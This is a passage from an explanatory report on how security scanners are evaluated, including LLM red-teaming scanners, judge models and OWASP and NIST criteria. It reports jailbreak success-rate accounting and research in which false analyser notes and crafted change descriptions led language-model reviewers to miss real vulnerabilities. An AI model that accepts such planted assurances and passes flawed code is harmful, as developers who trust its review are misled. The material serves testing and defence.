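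Some of the findings don't seem to be successful attacks. The reported attack success rate of 85% is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But the same results list 253 refusals and only 421 jailbreaks (401 full and 20 partial), which is 62% of the attacks. The number of findings rated medium or higher is also 421, so the other 152, all rated low, appear to be refusals.

One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The platform then set each severity from the type of goal and the judge's score, without considering any deployment. A job description in gendered language got the top score of 1.0 and a severity of "high". Another finding that scored 1.0 is titled "Production-Grade Shellcode Loader", but the printed code only looks up one Windows function, and a paragraph of prose describes the rest. The paper may have shortened that reply. Even with the agent, a malware specialist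 would need to read the full reply to decide whether it was dangerous.

The 573 findings come from 68 goals, an average of more than eight per goal. Many are probably the same weakness reached through different attacks, and a team that grouped them first could save much of the 143 hours.

### Language models that sort the findings

Language models can also do part of the checking, and most of the evidence again comes from static analysis. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) describes a tool that adds a language model to the analyser Semgrep. Its developers report that it cut false positives from 225 to 20 and average triage time by 91%. The drop in false positives means little without a count of the real flaws the model also discarded, since a filter that rejected every finding would leave no false positives.

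Du and colleagues used a better test, because Tencent employees had already judged the alarms in two rounds of review. Of 433 alarms from the company's own analyser, 328 were false and 105 were real. The best method combined a language model with a check on whether the program could ever reach the suspected bug. It removed 94–98% of the false alarms, leaving 7 to 20. Across all the methods tested, checking an alarm took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents.

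Du and colleagues say this method kept "high recall", meaning it retained most of the real bugs. At 90% recall, for example, it would still have discarded about ten of the 105 real bugs. They also developed the winning method themselves, and the alarms covered only null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. The results may not hold for flaws such as missing access checks, which depend more on what the program is for.

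In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how a language model comes to dismiss a real flaw. They asked models to judge C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and the fixed versions of those functions, and attached notes from a static analyser. Some notes were false. A false assurance stated that the vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and a false alarm stated that the fixed function was missing its check. The study used 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations.

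False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. True notes raised accuracy by only 2 points. The models saw each function in isolation, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a complete program.

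An attacker can exploit this trust. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions of code changes and refined them until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. They also cite a study in which coding agents filtered out most false positives from security analysers but risked suppressing real vulnerabilities.

Telling the model to distrust assurances seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new data. Checking each of the analyser's claims in a separate request and then showing the model which ones were wrong worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

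In LLM scanning, the equivalent of a false assurance is a harmful reply that the first evaluator marked safe. A second evaluator that reads this verdict before the reply may accept the mistake. Erez and colleagues avoided this by hiding earlier verdicts from their verifier. To recover some of the attacks that the first evaluator missed, a team has to give the second evaluator replies marked safe as well as flagged ones, and hide the verdicts on both.

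## Evaluation practices and buyers' criteria

In November 2004 the Application Security Consortium, a group of security vendors, announced a "Web Application Security Challenge" at a trade show in Washington. The vendors planned to write a minimum standard and then rate their own products against it. OWASP objected, in *An Open Letter (and Challenge) to the Application Security Consortium* (2004), that the flaws on the vendors' list closely matched the ones their type of product could already detect. The list left out common flaws that caused serious problems.

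The letter quotes Robert Graham, chief scientist at Internet Security Systems, who once mistyped a six-digit delivery tracking number and saw another customer's details because the shop had numbered its customers in order. Graham was talking about application firewalls, which filter attacks out of a site's traffic, but scanners also struggle to catch this kind of flaw. WackoPicko's member profiles contain it, and all eleven scanners tested in 2010 missed it.

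OWASP proposed a different test. Its members, who were the vendors' customers, would write open criteria based on flaws in real applications. OWASP would build an application with all of those flaws, and an independent company would run the products on it. The vendors would not see the code beforehand, and anyone could publish the results in full. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test.

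### Checklists for web scanners

The Web Application Security Consortium (WASC), a different group with a similar name, invited scanner vendors, penetration testers, researchers and users to volunteer for its scanner evaluation project (CGISecurity, 2007). The stated aim was to evaluate the technical side of scanners and "NOT the features provided by it". The first version of the criteria, which WASC (2009) announced two years later, was nevertheless mostly a list of features. Ory (2009), who had worked on the criteria, wrote on the blog of Watchfire, the maker of AppScan, that they covered crawling, parsing, session handling, testing and reporting.

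A buyer picks the features that matter, gives each a weight and scores the products. For example, if scanner X gets 9 out of 10 for crawling and 5 for reporting, while scanner Y gets 6 and 9, X wins by 7.8 to 6.9 when crawling has 70% of the weight, but Y wins by 8.1 to 6.2 when reporting does. It is sensible to let buyers choose the weights, but the totals are only as good as the scores. A vendor's feature list isn't enough to score a product, because a scanner that supports logins may still fail to log in to the buyer's site.

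WASC did not rank products. Its project leader, Brian Shura, promised an OWASP audience that he would not be "promoting or bashing" any scanner, according to OWASP's *Web Application Security Scanner Evaluation Criteria*. He also hoped developers would use the criteria to plan improvements. WASC (2013) later published a similar document for buyers of static analysers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already written something stricter. Black, Fong and colleagues (2008), in *Software Assurance Tools*, set six mandatory requirements for a web scanner. It must:

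- identify every type of flaw on a list
- report an attack that demonstrates each flaw
- give the location, input and context of the attack
- use a recognisable name for the flaw
- log in and stay logged in
- have an "acceptably low" false positive rate.

The specification gives no number for the false positive rate, so a vendor and a customer could disagree about whether a scanner complied. It also barely covers missed flaws. Black and colleagues point out that a scanner may find one SQL injection flaw and miss another because developers defend their sites in different ways, yet the specification makes finding flaws behind such defences optional.

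NIST listed a type of flaw only if existing tools already recognised it. OWASP had complained about much the same thing in 2004, although in NIST's case a public body chose the list, and a minimum standard that no product met would not have helped buyers. The list includes Graham's kind of flaw as "insecure direct object reference". The result of the WackoPicko study two years later suggests that NIST's specification had not yet made scanners good at finding this flaw, although the study did not test compliance with the specification.

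There is no good evidence that either WASC's criteria or NIST's specification changed what people bought.

### NIST's static analysis tool expositions

NIST also ran tests, which it called expositions to make clear that they were not contests. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) describes the first. Nine participants analysed up to six open-source programs in C and Java. Eight used software tools, and Aspect Security reviewed the code by hand. The toolmakers ran their own tools and had two weeks to return the results. They had to use versions built before they received the programs, which prevented last-minute tuning.

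The participants returned 47,925 warnings. NIST's analysts examined 5,899 of them, or 12%, concentrating on those the tools had rated most serious. They changed their criteria partway through and reversed some of their verdicts after GrammaTech commented on its results. They also replaced the labels "true positive" and "false positive" with "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". Okun and colleagues warn readers not to use the analysis to rate or choose tools.

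The fifth exposition used better test material. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* explains that a good test needs realistic code, a complete record of the flaws, and enough flaws for statistically significant results. No available test had all three. Large real programs lack a record of their flaws, known vulnerabilities are slow to locate in the code, and artificial examples aren't realistic. The NIST team used one test of each kind.

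It also used several measures instead of a single score. Coverage is the share of flaw types that a tool reports at all, and applicable recall is the share of flaws it finds among those types. Discrimination gives a tool credit for finding a flaw only if it does not also flag the matching safe code. These are three of the eight tools, on the artificial examples:

| Tool | Coverage | Applicable recall | Discrimination |
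|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42% | 25% | 86% |
| F | 9% | 56% | 93% |
| G | 35% | 2% | 45% |

If every type of flaw were equally common, tool F would find only about 5% of all flaws (9% × 56%) and tool B about 10%, even though tool F looks best on two of the three measures.

A buyer could not use these results to choose between B and F, because NIST withheld the tools' names. For the sixth exposition, NIST again promised to anonymise specific results "to encourage participation" and let makers withdraw before the December 2018 deadline. Delaitre (2023) announced the report in June 2023, "not without delay", when the versions tested were more than four years old.

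Toolmakers evidently found the expositions worthwhile, since eight to ten tools took part in each of the first four, and some makers kept returning until the sixth. The results can't show whether the tools improved, because the test programs changed, but they gave vendors something to advertise. TrustInSoft's *National Institute of Standards and Technology launches SATE* presents the company as the only one to attempt an optional test that excluded any tool with a single incorrect finding. The OWASP Benchmark, with its single score and named products, seems to have had more influence on buyers, but it also led to the dispute over Contrast's advertising.

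### OWASP's criteria for AI red teaming

Many buyers of LLM scanners can't tell whether a vendor tests how an AI system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026), published on February 4, is a checklist meant to help them. It covers both consultants and automated tools, and it separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools.

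Help Net Security warns buyers about vendors that pass off stock jailbreaks as their own work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or look only at a model's replies when the product can also take actions. Severity scores that nobody can explain or reproduce are another warning sign. Good vendors run repeatable multi-turn tests, find problems specific to the customer's system and have people verify the most serious findings. They also keep logs from which a customer can replay an attack step by step.

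These demands are useful, and several address failures of current scanners. The suggested measurements are less convincing. They include the jailbreak success rate, the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. All of them depend on an evaluator correctly judging what happened, but neither OWASP's summary nor Help Net Security's account mentions measuring the evaluator's true and false positive rates.

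Suppose two vendors send the same 1,000 attacks to the same chatbot, and 50 really succeed. Vendor A's evaluator has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it reports about 55 successes. Vendor B's has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15%, so it reports about 173. Vendor B's attacks seem stronger because it reports more successes, but its evaluator misses 20 of the 50 real ones, while Vendor A's misses five.

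Human verification would expose many of B's false alarms, at least among the findings rated severe. It would not find the 20 missed attacks, because nobody verifies replies that the evaluator has passed. Repeatability doesn't solve the problem either, because a string matcher makes the same mistakes on every run.

usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review of the OWASP guide by a German penetration-testing company, raises three other objections. usd argues that the guide's split between simple and advanced systems is too crude, since even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or connect to internal systems. It also thinks the guide gives too much space to automated tools and too little to the websites and servers around the model. The company sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in the second objection, but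 the first and third are sound. OWASP addresses the third in *AI security testing*, which names conventional penetration testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system.

OWASP has also published an overview of AI red-teaming products for the second quarter of 2026, listed with the criteria in its *Red Teaming & Evaluation*. No government or standards body appears to have issued a standard for the accuracy of LLM scanners.

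### A pass mark for each attack class

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A scanner whose evaluator fell below this minimum for a class of attack would not qualify as a test for that class, even if it had plenty of suitable prompts. This would stop vendors from advertising coverage based on prompts alone.

Brokman and colleagues don't suggest a number for the pass mark. If it were 80%, and accuracy were measured as agreement with Erez and colleagues' verifier, garak's default evaluators would qualify for five of the eleven categories from Erez and colleagues' study in the earlier table, and Grok-4.1 would qualify for seven. A scanner that used the better of the two in each category would qualify for nine, all except Topic and Encoding. The rule would give developers a reason to choose evaluators category by category, which Erez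 and colleagues also found worked best.

A pass mark for an evaluator needs a minimum true positive rate (TPR) and a maximum false positive rate (FPR), not a minimum accuracy. If 5% of attacks succeed, an evaluator that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The pass mark also has to allow for small samples. An evaluator that judges 42 of 50 labelled replies correctly scores 84%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 92%, so this result isn't enough to establish that it meets an 80% standard.

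Vendors might also respond by dropping the classes they find difficult. Their scanners would then resemble NIST's tool F, with good results on only a narrow range of flaws. Regulators could discourage this by requiring vendors to publish the classes their scanners do not qualify for.

Brokman and colleagues also want a shared platform where developers can upload scanners and compare them. Its tests would have to change continually to include new attacks and, judging by the history of public benchmarks, to make it harder for developers to tune their scanners to the tests.

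### A protocol for testing an LLM scanner

A buyer or an independent tester could combine these ideas in eight steps.

1. Build a private target with known weaknesses and known safe behaviour. A shop's assistant might have an order-lookup tool that accepts any customer's number, for example, and a safe twin whose tool checks who is asking. The scanner gets credit only if it reports the weakness in the first and not in the second. The target should also do some things that look alarming but are allowed, such as decoding Base64. Keeping it private guards against tuning, and the safe behaviour catches scanners that flag everything.

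2. Fix the versions of the scanner, the target model, the attacking model and the judge, along with their instructions and settings. As in NIST's expositions, the scanner should predate its maker's first sight of the target. Save every prompt and reply. Otherwise a change in a score could come from an update that nobody noticed.

3. Run the scanner with its default settings and again after an expert has set it up, and report the results separately. The default run shows what most users will get. The expert run answers the complaint that the tester forgot a login, as Suto apparently did with Acunetix, and the difference shows how much the setup is worth. Doupé and colleagues separated their three levels of setup for similar reasons.

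4. Repeat each scan at least five times and report how many runs found each weakness. A vendor that publishes only the combined result of several runs would make the product look much better than it will to a customer who scans once.

5. Have people label a sample of replies for each class of attack. They should work from written criteria and not see the evaluator's verdicts, and a second person should label at least some of the same replies. The sample has to include replies that the evaluator passed, or it can't reveal missed attacks.

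6. Calculate TPR and FPR for each class and each target. An overall average can hide a detector that is nearly always wrong, and an evaluator that works well on one model's replies may do badly on another's. These rates are also what a tester needs to correct the attack success rate.

7. Record the minutes people spend on setup, on checking findings and on reproducing them. Measured times would replace guesses such as Suto's 15 minutes for every error. A scanner with slightly fewer real findings may be the better purchase if it takes a quarter of the time to use.

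8. Publish the misses: the planted weaknesses that the scanner didn't find, the attack classes it doesn't test, and the runs that failed or timed out. Vendors rarely volunteer this information, and a buyer needs it to decide what to test by other means.

The choice of target limits what an evaluation can show. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are essential for testing the building, but they may make employees suspicious if the team is trying to trick its way in. A company worried about an agent that makes payments should test scanners against payment tools with planted weaknesses, since a scanner that is good at provoking offensive text may never test those tools.

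### How many replies to label

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled replies. For an FPR of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384. They all have to be harmless replies, and TPR needs a separate sample of harmful ones.

| Rate to estimate | Margin | Labelled replies needed |
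|---|---|---|
| FPR of 10% | 3 points | 384 harmless |
| FPR of 10% | 5 points | 138 harmless |
| TPR of 80% | 5 points | 246 harmful |
| TPR of 80% | 3 points | 683 harmful |

The formula is valid only if the replies are independent. Five replies to the same prompt usually aren't, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again in similar words. If the evaluator's errors on replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a sample with five replies per prompt must be three times as large, 1,152 replies instead of 384. Labeling one reply to each of 384 prompts takes less work, if the scanner has that many prompts.

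Harmful replies are harder to collect. If 5% of attacks succeed, a labeller has to read about 4,900 random replies to find 246 harmful ones. Labelling equal numbers of flagged and passed replies takes less reading, but the results then need weighting. The invented evaluator from the first section flagged 170 of 1,000 replies and passed 830. A labeller would find about 47 harmful replies among 100 flagged ones and about two among 100 passed ones. These raw counts would give a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 35%, when the true figures are 80% and 10%. The tester has to scale the flagged sample up to 170 and the passed sample up to 830 before calculating either rate.

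Even then, the TPR estimate is uncertain. It is about 83% if two of the 100 passed replies are harmful, but 66% if five are. When attacks rarely succeed, a tester has to label many more of the passed replies or accept a wide margin of error.

### Costs and objections

The full protocol is labor-intensive. To measure the FPR to within 3 points and the TPR to within 5 for eight classes of attack on one target, a tester needs 630 labeled replies per class, or 5,040 in total. If two people each spend two minutes labeling every reply, the work takes 336 hours, more than eight working weeks for one person. A second target doubles that time. These figures exclude building the target and finding the harmful replies.

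Few small teams can do that, but a smaller version is still worthwhile. One person could label 100 harmless and 50 harmful replies in each of the three classes that matter most to the product, which would take about 15 hours. An FPR of 10% would have a margin of about 6 points, and a TPR of 80% a margin of about 11. That is too imprecise for choosing between two good evaluators, but it is enough to identify a detector that is right one time in five. If an evaluator flags none of the 100 harmless replies, its FPR is probably below 3%.

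Two companies that use the same scanner on the same public model could also pool their labels, as long as they agree on what counts as harmful.

Secrecy creates a different problem, because outsiders can't check a private test. Khalil could repeat the WackoPicko study only because she had the application, but so did any vendor that wanted to tune a scanner to it. An independent tester, as OWASP proposed in 2004, would help if both vendors and buyers trusted it. Before the first scan, the tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list of planted weaknesses, which is a short fingerprint that would change if the list did. When the tester later released the list and retired the target, readers could confirm that nobody had altered the list to suit the results. They would still have to judge whether the weaknesses were a fair selection.

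A single private target also has too few weaknesses for a precise detection rate. If a scanner finds 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Those 20 weaknesses also may not resemble the ones in another company's product. Reporting which weaknesses each scanner found is safer than ranking scanners by their totals.

LLM scanners may change faster than anyone can test them. The garak scanner went from version 0.9 to 0.18 in about two years, so a study that takes six months will often describe an old release. Saving the replies helps when a new version changes only the detectors, because a tester can run the new detectors on the old labelled replies in an afternoon. New attacks still require new scans and new labels.
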